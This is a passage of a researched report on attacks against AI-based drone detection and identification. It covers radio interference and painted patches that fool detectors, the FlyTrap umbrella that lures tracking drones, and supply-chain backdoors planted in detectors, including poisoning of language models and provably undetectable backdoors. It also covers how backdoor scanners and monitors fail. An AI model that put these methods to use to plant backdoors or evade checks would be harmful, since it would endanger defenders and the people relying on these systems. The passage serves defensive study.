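| What the attacker had | Average precision for the target drone |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.90–0.98 |
| Random noise instead of computed interference | 0.90–0.98 |
| The detector itself (white-box) | 0.00–0.08 |
| Practice copies of all five designs | 0.23–0.54 |
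| A practice copy of the same design only | 0.35–0.62 |
| Practice copies of the other four designs (black-box) | 0.33–0.64 |

An attacker who knows the exact model can make it fail almost completely, while one who has never seen the defender's design can still remove a third to two-thirds of its performance. Attacks developed on several designs at once mostly worked better than those developed on the right one alone, which fits RAND's finding that keeping the model secret helps the defender little.

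The results varied more for the other three drones. With practice copies of all five designs, average precision for the Mavic Air fell to 0.04 on YOLOv5 but only to 0.80 on Faster R-CNN. For the Mavic Pro, average precision stayed at 0.90 and 0.92 on those two detectors, so the attack had almost no effect. Gazit and colleagues describe the results for these drones as typically similar to those for the Mavic 2 Zoom, which overstates the similarity.

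The over-the-air test targeted only the Mavic 2 Zoom, using the interference computed on all five designs, with the drones three, five and seven metres from the antenna. Without interference, the detectors missed at most 10 per cent of the target drone's signals. With it, three of the five missed at least 99.5 per cent at every distance. YOLOv9 missed 71.5 per cent at three metres and all of them at five and seven, and Faster R-CNN missed 88 to 91 per cent. The detectors missed 3 to 18 per cent of the other drones' signals with the interference, compared with 1 to 15 per cent without it.

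These figures are not directly comparable with the digital ones, though they look worse for the defender. Average precision includes detections at every score, while the over-the-air test counted a signal as missed if its score fell below 0.4. A signal that scored 0.3 would therefore count as a miss in the over-the-air test but still contribute to average precision. Lowering the threshold might recover some of these signals, but it would also cause more false alarms.

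The comparison with random noise was also made only digitally. In the over-the-air tests, the target drone kept to one predetermined channel while the other drones chose their own, so ordinary interference on that channel may account for part of the loss.

Gazit and colleagues call the work a proof of concept. They tested drones that were switched on but not flying, in an office a few metres from the receiver, which is very different from conditions at a defended site. Nobody has published the same test with a drone flying a kilometre away. The researchers propose adversarial training and software that looks for abnormal radio signals as defences, but they tested neither.

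Other kinds of radio detection may be unaffected. According to the trade publication DroneXL (2026), researchers from Ruhr University Bochum showed in 2023 how to decode the unencrypted identification messages that drones from the Chinese maker DJI broadcast, and a receiver that reads these messages does not depend on an image model. A drone that transmits nothing evades both kinds of detector without any computation, so the new attack is most useful to an operator who needs a live control or video link.

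### Drone or bird

Published tests of deliberate evasion against camera-based drone detectors are rare. In the most direct one, a master's thesis from the Politecnico di Torino titled *Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Deep-Learning Based UAV Detection*, Quaranta (2025) trained three versions of YOLO to find drones and tried to hide drones from them. He first tried ten patterns from earlier studies, including five from the work on parked aircraft by den Hollander's team, but they had limited effect on the new models. He then computed his own patterns, designed to cover the drone's whole visible surface like camouflage paint, and applied them digitally to 100 still pictures.

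The next table gives the share of drones that each detector found. The computed pattern is sand-coloured and was made with YOLOv10. It was the most effective of nine patterns by the thesis's own overall score.

| Detector | No pattern | Random noise over the drone | Computed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 96% | 62% | 44% |
| YOLOv8 | 91% | 68% | 42% |
| YOLOv10 | 91% | 74% | 38% |

The computed pattern clearly works better than noise, including on two models that were not used to design it, but noise alone accounts for about two-thirds of the loss on YOLOv5 and a third on YOLOv10. Quaranta also reports that his best patterns succeeded in every case when the detector had to be at least 90 per cent confident. A detector may also score many unpainted drones below that threshold, so the patterns may not account for all of that success.

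The choice of pictures is the result's main limitation. Quaranta left out pictures in which the drone was very small, because a pattern would barely be visible, but air-defence cameras need to find drones while they still look small. If each pixel covers two centimetres at the drone's distance, a quadcopter 35 centimetres wide is about 17 pixels across, and much of that is rotor and empty air. A computed pattern probably has little effect at that size.

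Paper titles can mislead readers about how much testing exists. *Adversarial Attacks Against AI-Powered Object Detection in Low-Altitude Defense*, from the Beijing Institute of Technology, presents its patches as a test of low-altitude security systems, but the test pictures show aircraft, not small drones.

Telling drones from birds has been the subject of a public competition since 2017. If a system labels a drone as a bird, the crew may never look at it again and so miss a threat. *Sequence Models for Drone vs Bird Classification* (2022) explains that distant birds are hard to tell from drones in a single picture. An earlier system that combined a detector with software for following each object still confused the two at a distance in most scenarios. The 2022 study therefore added a classifier that examines a series of frames, because movement can help distinguish birds from drones when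 their shapes look alike.

Published attacks on such classifiers are hard to find, and there may be none, so their resistance to deception is untested. There is reason to doubt it, because they often build on the same families of detector that fail against patches on cars, and they already make mistakes when nobody is trying to deceive them. An adversary might not need a computed pattern or any knowledge of the model. Drones and birds are already hard to tell apart, and a drone that is shaped like a bird or flies like one would exploit that. However, printed patterns may fail because a distant drone fills so few pixels, and a classifier that uses movement should be harder to fool with paint alone. Only trials with real drones at realistic distances could show how vulnerable these classifiers are.

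### An umbrella that draws a drone closer

The second experiment, from the University of California, Irvine, reverses the roles, with the deceived model on board the drone and a person on the ground using an umbrella to defend against it. Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, call the umbrella holder the attacker, as is usual in computer security, but in defensive use the drone is the threat. The team presented the work at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in February 2026.

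Many consumer drones can follow a person without a pilot steering them. The user draws a box around the person on a screen, and the drone keeps the image inside the box as a template. In each new frame, a program called a single-object tracker searches for the best match and returns a box with a confidence score. The drone turns to keep the box in the centre and flies forwards or backwards to keep it the same size.

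The size of the box stands in for distance. A person of height *H* at distance *d* appears in the picture with height *fH*/*d*, where *f* is a constant of the lens. If the drone starts at distance *d*₀, it tries to hold the height at *fH*/*d*₀. Now suppose that a pattern makes the tracker put its box around a smaller region of height *H*′. The box has shrunk, so the drone flies forwards as if the person had walked away. It stops when *fH*′/*d* equals *fH*/*d*₀, which gives:

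*d* = *d*₀ × *H*′/*H*

If a drone is following a person 1.8 metres tall from 12 metres away and its tracker settles on a region 0.6 metres high, the drone will move in and stop at 4 metres. If the box keeps shrinking as the drone approaches, the drone will not stop before it collides. Xie and colleagues computed some of their patterns to produce this effect, by simulating what the camera would see at each step of the approach. *Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023) had already described white-box patches meant to give an attacker control of an autonomous multirotor. FlyTrap applied the idea to the follow function of commercial drones.

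An umbrella suits the purpose because it is large, nearly flat and easy to aim at a drone overhead. None of the commercial drones reacted in ten tests with a plain black umbrella, so hiding behind one is not enough.

### What happened with real drones

The paper's 100 per cent success rate comes from tests in which the drone did not fly. For safety, an operator carried a purpose-built drone towards the umbrella until the tracking box returned to its original size. The attacker knew the tracker's internals. Each combination of tracker and pattern had seven trials, from starting distances of 6 to 12 metres. One criterion for success was a final distance of 9 metres or less, about the range of a net gun, and several trials started within that distance.

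The stricter criterion, a final distance of half a metre, is more informative. The progressive patterns met it in all seven trials against both trackers the team tested them on, and the simpler patterns never did. With only seven trials, the true success rate could still be as low as about 65 per cent.

In the tests on commercial products the drones did fly, and the attacker did not know their software. Each model made ten flights.

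| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Came within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | already closer | already closer | 6 |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | already closer | already closer | 8 |

With so few flights, six successes in ten could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent, but the results show that products on sale have the weakness. The team also caught a Mini 4 Pro with a net gun after drawing it in, and hit a HoverAir with the umbrella. Xie and colleagues suspect that the two light drones crashed because they lack the Mini 4 Pro's check on the tracker's state, and so sped up to catch a target that seemed to be moving away.

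Only one of the printed umbrellas worked on the commercial drones, and it was not one of the progressive designs. Those designs transferred poorly to other trackers, succeeding 4 per cent of the time on average in computer tests, compared with 13 per cent for the simpler patterns. The pattern that could pull a known tracker all the way in was therefore not the one that fooled unknown trackers, so the two sets of results should not be combined.

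Distance is another limit. The team designed the patterns for tracking within 20 metres, which is typical of consumer drones following a person, and some still worked at 30 or 40 metres. Xie and colleagues note that police drones with powerful zoom lenses can follow a vehicle from as far as 4.8 kilometres. A person on the ground is unlikely to see a drone that far away, and so is unlikely to be able to point an umbrella at it. The effect also weakened considerably when the umbrella was about 30 degrees off target.

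The paper lists drones that carry explosives among the threats people might use the method against. It seems a poor defence against them, because a drone sent to strike a person is already trying to get close, and drawing it within net range could also bring the explosive within lethal range. FlyTrap makes more sense against surveillance, but that use also carries a risk. Alfred Chen, one of the team's leaders, told Magill (2026), in *The $20 Counter-Drone Tool You Probably Already Own*, that the discovery was "a double-edged sword" because it could protect people whom stalkers follow by drone but also help suspects escape the police.

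The team reported the weakness to both manufacturers, according to UC Irvine (2026). DJI confirmed this to Military.com for *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method* (2026) but declined to discuss the uses described, saying its products are not intended for military use. HoverAir does not appear to have replied publicly, and the press coverage mentions no fix from either company.

A fix may be difficult, because three published defences did not hold up well when Xie and colleagues tested them, mostly with patterns applied digitally. One, PercepGuard, raises an alarm when a box does not change shape and position as a pedestrian's would. It caught 61 per cent of the ordinary attacks but only 3 per cent after the team computed the patterns to evade it. A second, VOGUES, compares the tracker with a separate person detector and an estimate of body posture. It still caught 52 per cent of the adapted attacks,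 but it also raised an alarm for 66 per cent of plain umbrellas, so its alarms are weak evidence of an attack. The third monitors the drone's own movements for abrupt changes. It failed at every setting the team tried in simulation, because the tracker's errors make the drone approach smoothly.

DroneXL suggests checking the camera against satellite positioning, motion or depth sensors. Measuring distance directly would expose the deception, because the umbrella is getting closer while the tracking program calculates that the person is moving away. According to the same article, the original HoverAir X1 has no obstacle sensors, so it has nothing on board to check its camera against.

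### Combining sensors, and the danger of letting one wake the others

Counter-drone crews can apply the same principle on a larger scale by combining different types of sensor, because a deception aimed at one type seldom affects the others. A pattern on a drone's body leaves its radio link and sound unchanged. Radio interference does not change its radar echo, and a drone that keeps radio silence is still visible to a camera. To defeat radar, radio receiver, camera and microphone together, an attacker needs several measures working at once on one small aircraft, and each adds weight, expense or flight restrictions. *AI-driven Intrusion Detection for UAV in Smart Urban Ecosystems* (2026), a survey, finds that both visual and radio-based detection can be manipulated, and recommends combining sensors and keeping human operators in charge of critical decisions.

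How much protection this gives depends on whether all the sensors search or, as is usual, one alerts the next. Suppose, as an invented example, that a drone has a 90 per cent chance of escaping the receiver and a 50 per cent chance of escaping the camera, that each sensor wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless objects, and that the sensors' errors are independent.

| Arrangement | Chance that the drone escapes | False alarms among 990 harmless objects |
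|---|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 90% | 20 |
| Both search, and either can raise the alarm | 45% | 39 |
| Receiver alerts, then camera must confirm | 95% | 0.4 |

When both sensors search, the drone has to escape both, and the chance of that is 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. When the camera only checks the receiver's alerts, the drone escapes if the receiver misses it, or if the receiver finds it and the camera fails to confirm it. That chance is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.95. Adding the camera in this way makes a missed threat slightly more likely than with the receiver alone, because the camera can only reject alerts. An attacker who can deceive the first sensor therefore does not need to deceive the later ones.

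The sequence protects very well against false alarms, and it directs the high-magnification camera, which sees only a small part of the sky. A reasonable compromise is to let at least two different sensors, such as radar and a radio receiver, start an alert independently, and to have the camera sweep the likely approaches even when neither has detected anything. Crews would then have to deal with more false alarms, and the system would need a rule for cases where the sensors disagree. If radar detects a small moving object and the receiver detects nothing, the object may be a bird, a drone flying without transmitting, or a drone whose signal somebody is hiding. Software that relied on the receiver in such cases would let an attacker avoid an alert by keeping the drone silent or hiding its signal, even though radar had detected it.

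Alerts can also weaken the second check if the receiver passes on the label "drone" along with a direction. The camera software or its operator may then need less evidence to agree, in which case the two judgements are no longer independent. A false signal could then lead the software or operator to confirm a distant bird as a drone.

Neither the radio experiment nor FlyTrap included a second type of sensor, so the benefit of combining sensor types against a deliberate attack has been inferred more than measured. A useful trial would fly the same disguised drone past a complete system, first with every sensor searching and then with the usual chain of alerts, and compare how often it got through.

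## Backdoors planted through the supply chain

Unlike patches, umbrellas and radio interference, a backdoor changes the defender's model. It is planted before the system goes into service or during an update, and stays hidden until the trigger appears in the camera's view. A trigger painted on a drone could make a detector report a bird or nothing, and a trigger on a harmless object could produce a false alarm.

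### Where an attacker can get in

A company that makes a drone detector seldom builds every part of it. It may buy pictures, pay a contractor to draw and label boxes around the objects in them, start from a model that someone else trained on everyday photographs, and rent computers for the training. After delivery, it sends out updates. An outsider could tamper with the model at any of these steps.

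An attacker who can only supply data is in the weakest position. *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) assumes an attacker who publishes a poisoned image dataset online and has no control over what its users do with it. A dishonest labelling contractor has a similar role but knows that a particular customer will use the work.

An attacker who controls the training can do much more. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes one customer who sends a model's design to an outside company for training, and another who downloads a ready-made model and adapts it. In the first case, the attacker can change anything about the training as long as the finished model has the agreed design and is accurate enough. Tampered training code could give an attacker similar control even if the customer ran it on their own computers.

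Updates reopen all of these routes, and in wartime they can be urgent. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) gives the example of Maven, the Pentagon's image-analysis software. Its vision models had been trained on pictures of the Middle East and were of little use over Ukraine after the Russian invasion, so satellite pictures of Ukraine had to be added to the training data.

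Armed forces also have a reason to use data they did not collect. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target*, military decision-support systems generally work better with more data, which encourages their users to mix secret sources with commercial and public ones. But in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical for any single organisation to fully vet the public datasets and third-party models it relies on.

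### A sticky note on a stop sign

Gu and colleagues began with handwritten digits. Their backdoored models had an error rate on ordinary digits at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a model without a backdoor. When a digit carried a small bright mark, the models gave the attacker's chosen answer at least 99.9 per cent of the time.

The team then tested backdoors on American road signs, using 8,612 pictures of stop, speed-limit and warning signs and the detector Faster R-CNN. The triggers were a yellow square and pictures of a bomb and a flower, each about the size of a sticky note. The detector without a backdoor classified 90.0 per cent of ordinary signs correctly, and the one with the yellow-square backdoor classified 89.3 per cent correctly. But when a stop sign had the yellow square on it, the backdoored detector classified it as a speed-limit sign 90.3 per cent of the time.

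Accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs, the category the attacker had chosen as the backdoor's output, fell from 88.3 per cent to 82.9 per cent with the yellow-square backdoor and to 76.3 per cent with the bomb. A careful buyer might have noticed this drop, but the averages hide it, so it makes sense to test each category separately.

In a physical test, the team put a yellow note on a stop sign near their office. The detector classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence. The test used only one photograph, so it shows that a physical trigger can work but not how often.

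Another version of the backdoor gave marked signs random wrong labels, and accuracy on them fell to 1.3 per cent. A detector without the backdoor still classified 82.0 per cent of the marked signs correctly, so the sticker itself accounts for only a small part of the loss.

Gu and colleagues also took a backdoored model trained on American traffic signs and retrained it on clean pictures of Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting customer might. The table compares the retrained model with one retrained in the same way from an original without a backdoor.

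| Model retrained on Swedish signs | Accuracy on ordinary signs | Accuracy on marked signs |
|---|---|---|
| From an honest American model | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| From a backdoored American model | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| From a model with a strengthened backdoor | 68.3% | 45.1% |

The backdoor survived retraining but was much weaker. The original model had misread more than nine in ten marked signs, whereas the retrained model made only about nine more errors per 100 marked signs than a model without the backdoor. Strengthening the backdoor caused more errors on marked signs, but it also reduced accuracy on ordinary signs, which might have led the customer to reject the model.

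### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

A buyer usually tests a model on pictures that the supplier has not seen and accepts it if enough of the answers are right. When a share *q* of such pictures contains the trigger, a test of *n* pictures has a (1 − *q*)ⁿ chance of containing no trigger. If the trigger appears by chance in one picture in 100,000, for example, a test of 10,000 pictures has a 90 per cent chance of containing none.

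Even if a picture containing the trigger does appear in a test, the result is unlikely to attract attention. In a test of 10,000 pictures, a detector that is right 90 per cent of the time makes about 1,000 mistakes, and the triggered picture adds one more. A larger test estimates the ordinary error rate more precisely but does little to help find a trigger that the tester has no reason to look for.

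Taking the test pictures from the same source as the training pictures can make a backdoor even harder to detect. If that source is poisoned, some of the test pictures may carry both the trigger and the attacker's false label. The backdoored model would give that label, and the test would count it as correct.

### Phantom objects and missing ones

Road-sign experiments mostly concern wrong labels, but a backdoor can also make an object detector report objects that aren't there or miss ones that are. Chan and colleagues tested four effects on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, with "person" as the attacker's chosen category. They used two standard collections of everyday photographs, COCO and VOC, and inserted the trigger digitally.

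They then retrained backdoored models on clean pictures. The ranges below cover the different detectors and, before retraining, the different collections.

| What the trigger does | Equivalent error in air defence | Success before retraining | Success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creates an object that is not there | False alarm | 95–98% | 92–94% |
| Changes the category of the object it is on | False alarm or missed threat | 59–88% | about 18% |
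| Changes the category of every object in the picture | False alarm or missed threat | 47–76% | about 14% |
| Makes the object it is on disappear | Missed threat | 55–80% | 51–63% |

A phantom object is the easiest effect to produce and the hardest to remove, because the model only has to recognise the trigger. Changing an object's category also depends on how the model represents the original object, and the two datasets define some categories differently. Chan and colleagues suggest that retraining disrupts this link. To check that the trigger was not just covering people up, they tested it on detectors without a backdoor, and fewer than 5 per cent of the objects disappeared.

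These results are a poor guide to success rates against small drones, because Chan and colleagues attribute some of the lower success on COCO to its many small objects.

### Weaker attacks than first reported, and a stronger one

Several later papers claimed high success rates for backdoors in detectors. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) repeated some of these attacks with stricter measurements and found that many were less effective than reported. One problem was that a detector could report an object's true category as well as the attacker's. On everyday photographs, the BadDet attack made three detectors report the attacker's category for more than 99 per cent of marked objects, but they still reported the true category for 45 to 76 per cent. If a counter-drone detector drew two boxes around the same object, one labelled "bird" and the other "drone", the crew might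 still get an alert.

Claims about disappearing objects had a similar weakness. Earlier teams measured a fall in average precision across a whole set of pictures, but duplicate or misplaced boxes can also lower average precision. Dunnett and colleagues instead checked whether the detector still found each marked object.

They also developed a stronger attack that requires control over the training process as well as the data. The next table compares it with the better of two related disappearance attacks that change only the data. They trained the models on pictures of road signs with a digital blue square, then tested them on new digital pictures and on photographs of real signs with a real square.

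| Detector | Control of training, digital trigger | Control of training, real trigger | Data only, digital trigger | Data only, real trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 94% | 60% | 59% | 15% |
| Faster R-CNN | 95% | 62% | 4% | 0.5% |
| DINO | 98% | 85% | 94% | 70% |
| YOLOv5 | 93% | 66% | 65% | 36% |

Real triggers worked less well than digital ones in every case, but an attacker who controlled the training still hid most of the marked signs. The 0.5 per cent figure for Faster R-CNN is a useful control because it means the square alone hid almost no signs from that detector.

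Dunnett and colleagues conclude that poisoned data alone is an unreliable way to plant a backdoor in an object detector. Increasing the share of poisoned pictures either failed to help or damaged ordinary accuracy. The data-only attack still hid 70 per cent of the real signs from DINO. An older data-only attack beat the new method at making YOLOv5 mislabel signs, producing the attacker's label on 82 per cent of real signs compared with 68 per cent. Versions of YOLO are common in research on drone detection, so this exception matters to counter-drone developers.

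The stronger attack could also reduce accuracy on clean pictures. On everyday photographs, it lowered DINO's average precision from 50.4 to 44.4 per cent, while the other two detectors lost only about one point. A buyer could notice the six-point loss only if they had trained a copy of the same design without the backdoor for comparison.

In most cases, more than 40 per cent of the marked objects still disappeared after the team retrained with 50 or 100 clean pictures. A defence ministry could use far more, but the BadDet results suggest that even retraining on a full collection may leave a disappearance backdoor working about half the time.

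Researchers have also tried everyday objects as triggers. *CIS-BA* (2025) describes an early physical attack that used a T-shirt, and notes that triggers edited into pictures work less well in real settings. *DETOUR* (2026) examines triggers that work from several fields of view, which would matter for a drone that turns as it flies. There appears to be no published test of a physical backdoor trigger on a small drone filmed from the ground at air-defence distances.

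### Patches and backdoors compared

An attacker who uses a patch must understand the system already in the field, whereas more of the work for a backdoor comes earlier and concerns the people who build the system.

| | Adversarial patch | Supply-chain backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| When the attacker acts | After the defender has trained the model | Before delivery or an update, and again when showing the trigger |
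| Access needed | To the object or its surroundings | To the data, labels, original model, training process or update, and later to an object that can carry the trigger |
| Knowledge needed | The model or a good substitute | The supplier, how it builds the model and which categories it uses |
| Study of the fielded sensor | Detailed: resolution, distance, angle and part of the spectrum | Less detailed, but the sensor must be able to see the trigger |
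| Units affected | Those whose models respond to the same pattern | Potentially every unit that receives the compromised model |
| How long it lasts | Until the defender changes the model or sensor enough | Potentially through several updates, until the maker replaces the model |
| How the defender finds it | By seeing the patch, or from unusual scores | By auditing the data, testing the model or investigating repeated failures |
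| How the defender repairs it | By retraining on pictures of the patch or adding another sensor | By rebuilding from trusted data and a trusted model, because removal is uncertain |

A backdoor could therefore do more damage than a patch. If 200 batteries use the same compromised model, one trigger could work against all of them. The repair is also more urgent, because crews may have to stop relying on the classifier everywhere until the maker supplies a clean replacement.

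The attacker can also choose a trigger more freely. A patch needs a computed pattern, which often looks strange, but Gu and colleagues point out that a backdoor can respond to something less noticeable. The trigger can be an ordinary sticker or marking if the model has learned to react to it.

### The reconnaissance that a backdoor still needs

A supply-chain attack still requires reconnaissance. The attacker doesn't have to examine the fielded sensor or compute a pattern for it, but does have to reach a supplier whose work ends up in the right system. Identifying that supplier may be harder than finding out what type of camera a vehicle carries.

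An attacker who publishes a poisoned dataset doesn't need to infiltrate a particular company, but can't be sure who will use the data. The intended victim might ignore it, or the attacker's own side might download it. An attacker who poisons only the data also benefits from knowing the detector's design, as the difference between 0.5 and 70 per cent in Dunnett and colleagues' tests shows.

The trigger then has to be visible when the system makes its decision. Like a patch, a coloured marking may not show up in an infrared image or may be too small to make out at long range. If radar raises the alert and a person examines the object before firing, deceiving the camera software may not be enough.

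Some invented figures show how these conditions combine. Suppose the attacker has a 30 per cent chance of reaching the right supplier. If that succeeds, the backdoor has a 60 per cent chance of surviving further training, and if it survives, the sensor has a 50 per cent chance of capturing the trigger clearly. The overall chance is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 9 per cent. For an attacker who knew the right supplier and already had access to it, the chance would be 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 per cent.

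An insider comes closest to attacking without separate reconnaissance. A dishonest engineer at the company that trains the final model may already know its sensor, categories and update schedule, although learning these through a job is also a form of reconnaissance.

### Searching pictures and models for hidden triggers

Chan and colleagues proposed Detector Cleanse, which defends a model by checking the pictures it receives. It blends pieces of clean objects into each detected object and measures how the category scores change. An ordinary object's scores should become mixed. If a trigger controls the result, the scores may stay unusually certain, or become unusually uncertain when the trigger suppresses an object.

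The team tested this on 500 clean and 500 poisoned pictures. For phantom objects at the middle setting, they reported that the method missed 4.1 per cent of the poisoned pictures, wrongly flagged 4.9 per cent of the clean ones, and was 91.0 per cent accurate. These figures are inconsistent, because with equal numbers of clean and poisoned pictures, those error rates would give an accuracy of 95.5 per cent. If the accuracy figure is right, the overall error rate is 9.0 per cent, not the 4.5 per cent implied by the two error rates.

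Triggers would be so rare that nearly every warning would be false even at the lower error rate. With 10,000 clean pictures a day, the crew would get 490 false warnings.

The other approach is to inspect the model before anyone uses it. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, ran the TrojAI programme to do this. IARPA announced it in 2019, began work in 2020 and extended it in 2022 to cover more kinds of AI and the removal of backdoors. The final report followed in January 2026. The programme concentrated on finished models because buyers often cannot see the data or process used to make them.

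Reese and colleagues describe two main methods of detection. The first, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in the model's internal numbers without running the model on any pictures. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has reference models to compare against. In large models, the traces of a backdoor can be too faint to detect.

Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour to reconstruct a possible trigger. For example, a program might search for a small pattern that makes the model give the same wrong answer for pictures of many different objects. This takes much more computing, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as models grew.

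A suspicious test result does not prove sabotage. The TrojAI teams found that models nobody has tampered with can develop "natural trojans" by learning misleading shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grass. The classifier described earlier, which sorts drones by snow and grass, has the same kind of weakness. An adversary could exploit it without tampering with the supply chain, and a tester might be unable to tell whether someone had planted it.

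Detectors of backdoors in image models also often failed on language models, and the teams needed considerable work to adapt them. Reese and colleagues regard complete removal as unsolved, because a repaired model may still contain part of the backdoor. For an air-defence buyer, replacing a suspect model is therefore safer than trying to clean it, provided the replacement does not come from the same compromised source.

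### A mathematical limit on inspection

Better tools may not find every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some are beyond the reach of any practical test, if standard assumptions in cryptography hold. They compare an honestly trained classifier *h* with a backdoored one *h*′. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test *T* that a computer can run in a reasonable time:

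Pr[*T*(*h*′) raises an alarm] − Pr[*T*(*h*) raises an alarm] ≈ 0

The test then raises alarms equally often for honest and backdoored models, so an alarm tells the buyer nothing.

One result applies to any classifier but assumes that the tester can only submit inputs and see the answers. It relies on digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message came from the holder of a secret key. The backdoored classifier behaves differently only when an input contains the equivalent of a valid signature. Finding such an input without the key would be as hard as forging a signature. Even a tester who has seen some triggered inputs cannot make new ones.

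In a second result, the tester has the complete model and its training data. The dishonest trainer uses the agreed data and method and tampers only with the random numbers that start the training. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this backdoor is also undetectable in certain simple models, including networks with a single hidden layer. The proof does not extend to the much more complicated object detectors in counter-drone systems.

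The threat to cameras is narrower than the proofs might suggest, because these backdoors respond to small, exact changes in the input, which a painted object seen through haze and a moving lens would probably not reproduce. Goldwasser and colleagues also think that backdoors planted through poisoned data are probably not undetectable in this strong sense, because statistical checks can reveal them. Their results mainly concern a dishonest trainer, and they mean that a buyer cannot take a clean inspection as proof that a model has no backdoor.

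They discuss three ways to limit the danger without finding the backdoor, each with a weakness:

- The trainer could prove mathematically that it followed the agreed procedure, with random numbers from a trusted source. This takes extra computing and works poorly when the customer also depends on the trainer's expertise to choose the procedure.
- The customer could train the model a little further. The signature-based backdoors can survive this.
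- The customer could add random noise to each input. This helps only if the customer knows how large the attacker's changes may be, and too much noise makes the model useless.

### DARPA's attempt to test battlefield systems

Most of this evidence comes from laboratories. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, started the Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) programme to find out how much of it applies in the field. DARPA describes the operational risks as largely unknown because researchers have not demonstrated the attacks in operational settings.

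SABER's main aim is to build a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. The team would combine data poisoning, physical patches, electronic warfare and other methods, as an enemy might. According to DARPA, programme manager Nathaniel Bastian sees no well-developed capability for assessing AI-enabled battlefield systems already in use.

The solicitation dates from 12 March 2025, according to GovernmentContracts.us' *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*. It concerns autonomous ground and aerial systems that could enter service within one to three years, so its results will not apply directly to air-defence batteries. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) states that the red team will receive different amounts of information about the target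 to measure the effect of access. The team must also consider several sensors together, including colour cameras and lidar on the ground vehicle and colour and thermal cameras on the drone.

This design could help determine how much reconnaissance each kind of attack needs. As of October 2026, DARPA does not appear to have published any SABER test results.

### Provenance checks and certification

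Because inspecting a finished model is imperfect, official advice also covers where its parts came from. In 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners issued an information sheet on AI data security. Citing this sheet, ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes data as a critical part of the AI supply chain that affects every phase of a system's life. Reese and colleagues recommend combining careful data sourcing, provenance checks on models, filtering during use and continuous monitoring. They also advise having a dedicated red team or certification body test models before critical use.

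A provenance check establishes where a file came from and whether anyone has changed it since. For example, a supplier can publish a digital fingerprint of a dataset, and a buyer can confirm that its copy has the same one. This detects a substitution during delivery, but not false labels that a dishonest labeller added before the supplier took the fingerprint.

In April 2026, ARI proposed that Congress require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract for an AI system. The supplier would have to meet standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability. It would also have to provide a "model card", a standard document that lists the training data and its gaps, the conditions in which the model has passed tests, its known failures and its unsuitable uses.

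The obvious objection to certification is that it could delay adoption. ARI itself reports that the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, has called for AI adoption at "wartime speed", and that the Pentagon considers slow adoption worse than adoption with unresolved safety problems. The objection is serious for counter-drone crews, because a system cannot protect anyone until it arrives. ARI answers that programmes become harder to change once they are in service, so early checks may save time later. ARI also proposes a five-second minimum for human decisions before autonomous lethal engagements, with an exemption for time-critical defensive systems, but it describes no such exemption for certification.

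Certification also cannot guarantee that a model has no backdoor. The mathematical results rule out a universal test, and a model card is reliable only if the people who fill it in are honest. An update after the contract award could add a backdoor that the original certificate did not cover, so buyers would need to repeat at least some checks for each new version.

The proposal would probably do more against ordinary failures than against sabotage. A card stating that a drone detector was not trained on images of snow would be useful to a commander in winter, whether or not anyone had tampered with the model. The proposal would help against backdoors mainly by giving investigators a record of datasets, suppliers and versions to search after a failure.

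### No publicly documented case

There appears to be no publicly documented backdoor in a fielded military identification system. The closest reported poisoning attempts involve text. ExecutiveGov describes efforts by the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts, to make chatbots repeat propaganda. It also reports an experiment in which 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor in language models of various sizes, making them produce gibberish after a trigger word. Neither case shows how many poisoned images an attacker would need to plant a backdoor in a drone detector.

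The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that none exists. Armed forces may not recognise a backdoor, and they have reasons to keep one secret if they find it. RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, a study for the British Foreign Office published in September 2026, warns that a deliberate attack can be difficult to distinguish from an ordinary malfunction. It works through five scenarios and recommends reviews after significant incidents and more information sharing between allies.

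Ordinary errors can have serious consequences. Homeland Security Newswire reports that the American military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to believe it was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The article presents this as an example of the risk of combining secret and public data, not as sabotage. To establish whether someone had planted such an error, investigators would need the exact model in use at the time, its inputs and its training history, and they might never find out if the maker had overwritten the model with an update.

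## Deliberate deception of identification in war

Armed forces were deceiving each other's identification equipment long before anyone trained a detector on photographs. In the best-documented cases, one side sent challenge signals that the other side's IFF transponders answered. There is much less public evidence about deceiving machine vision in combat, and it is mostly satellite pictures and expert guesses about what they show.

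### Making the enemy's transponder answer

From 1941, German aircraft carried a transponder called Erstling, which replied to challenges from German radar stations. Later in the war, British fighters hunting German night fighters carried Perfectos, a device that sent a challenge that triggered the same reply. The British crews used the reply to find the German aircraft.
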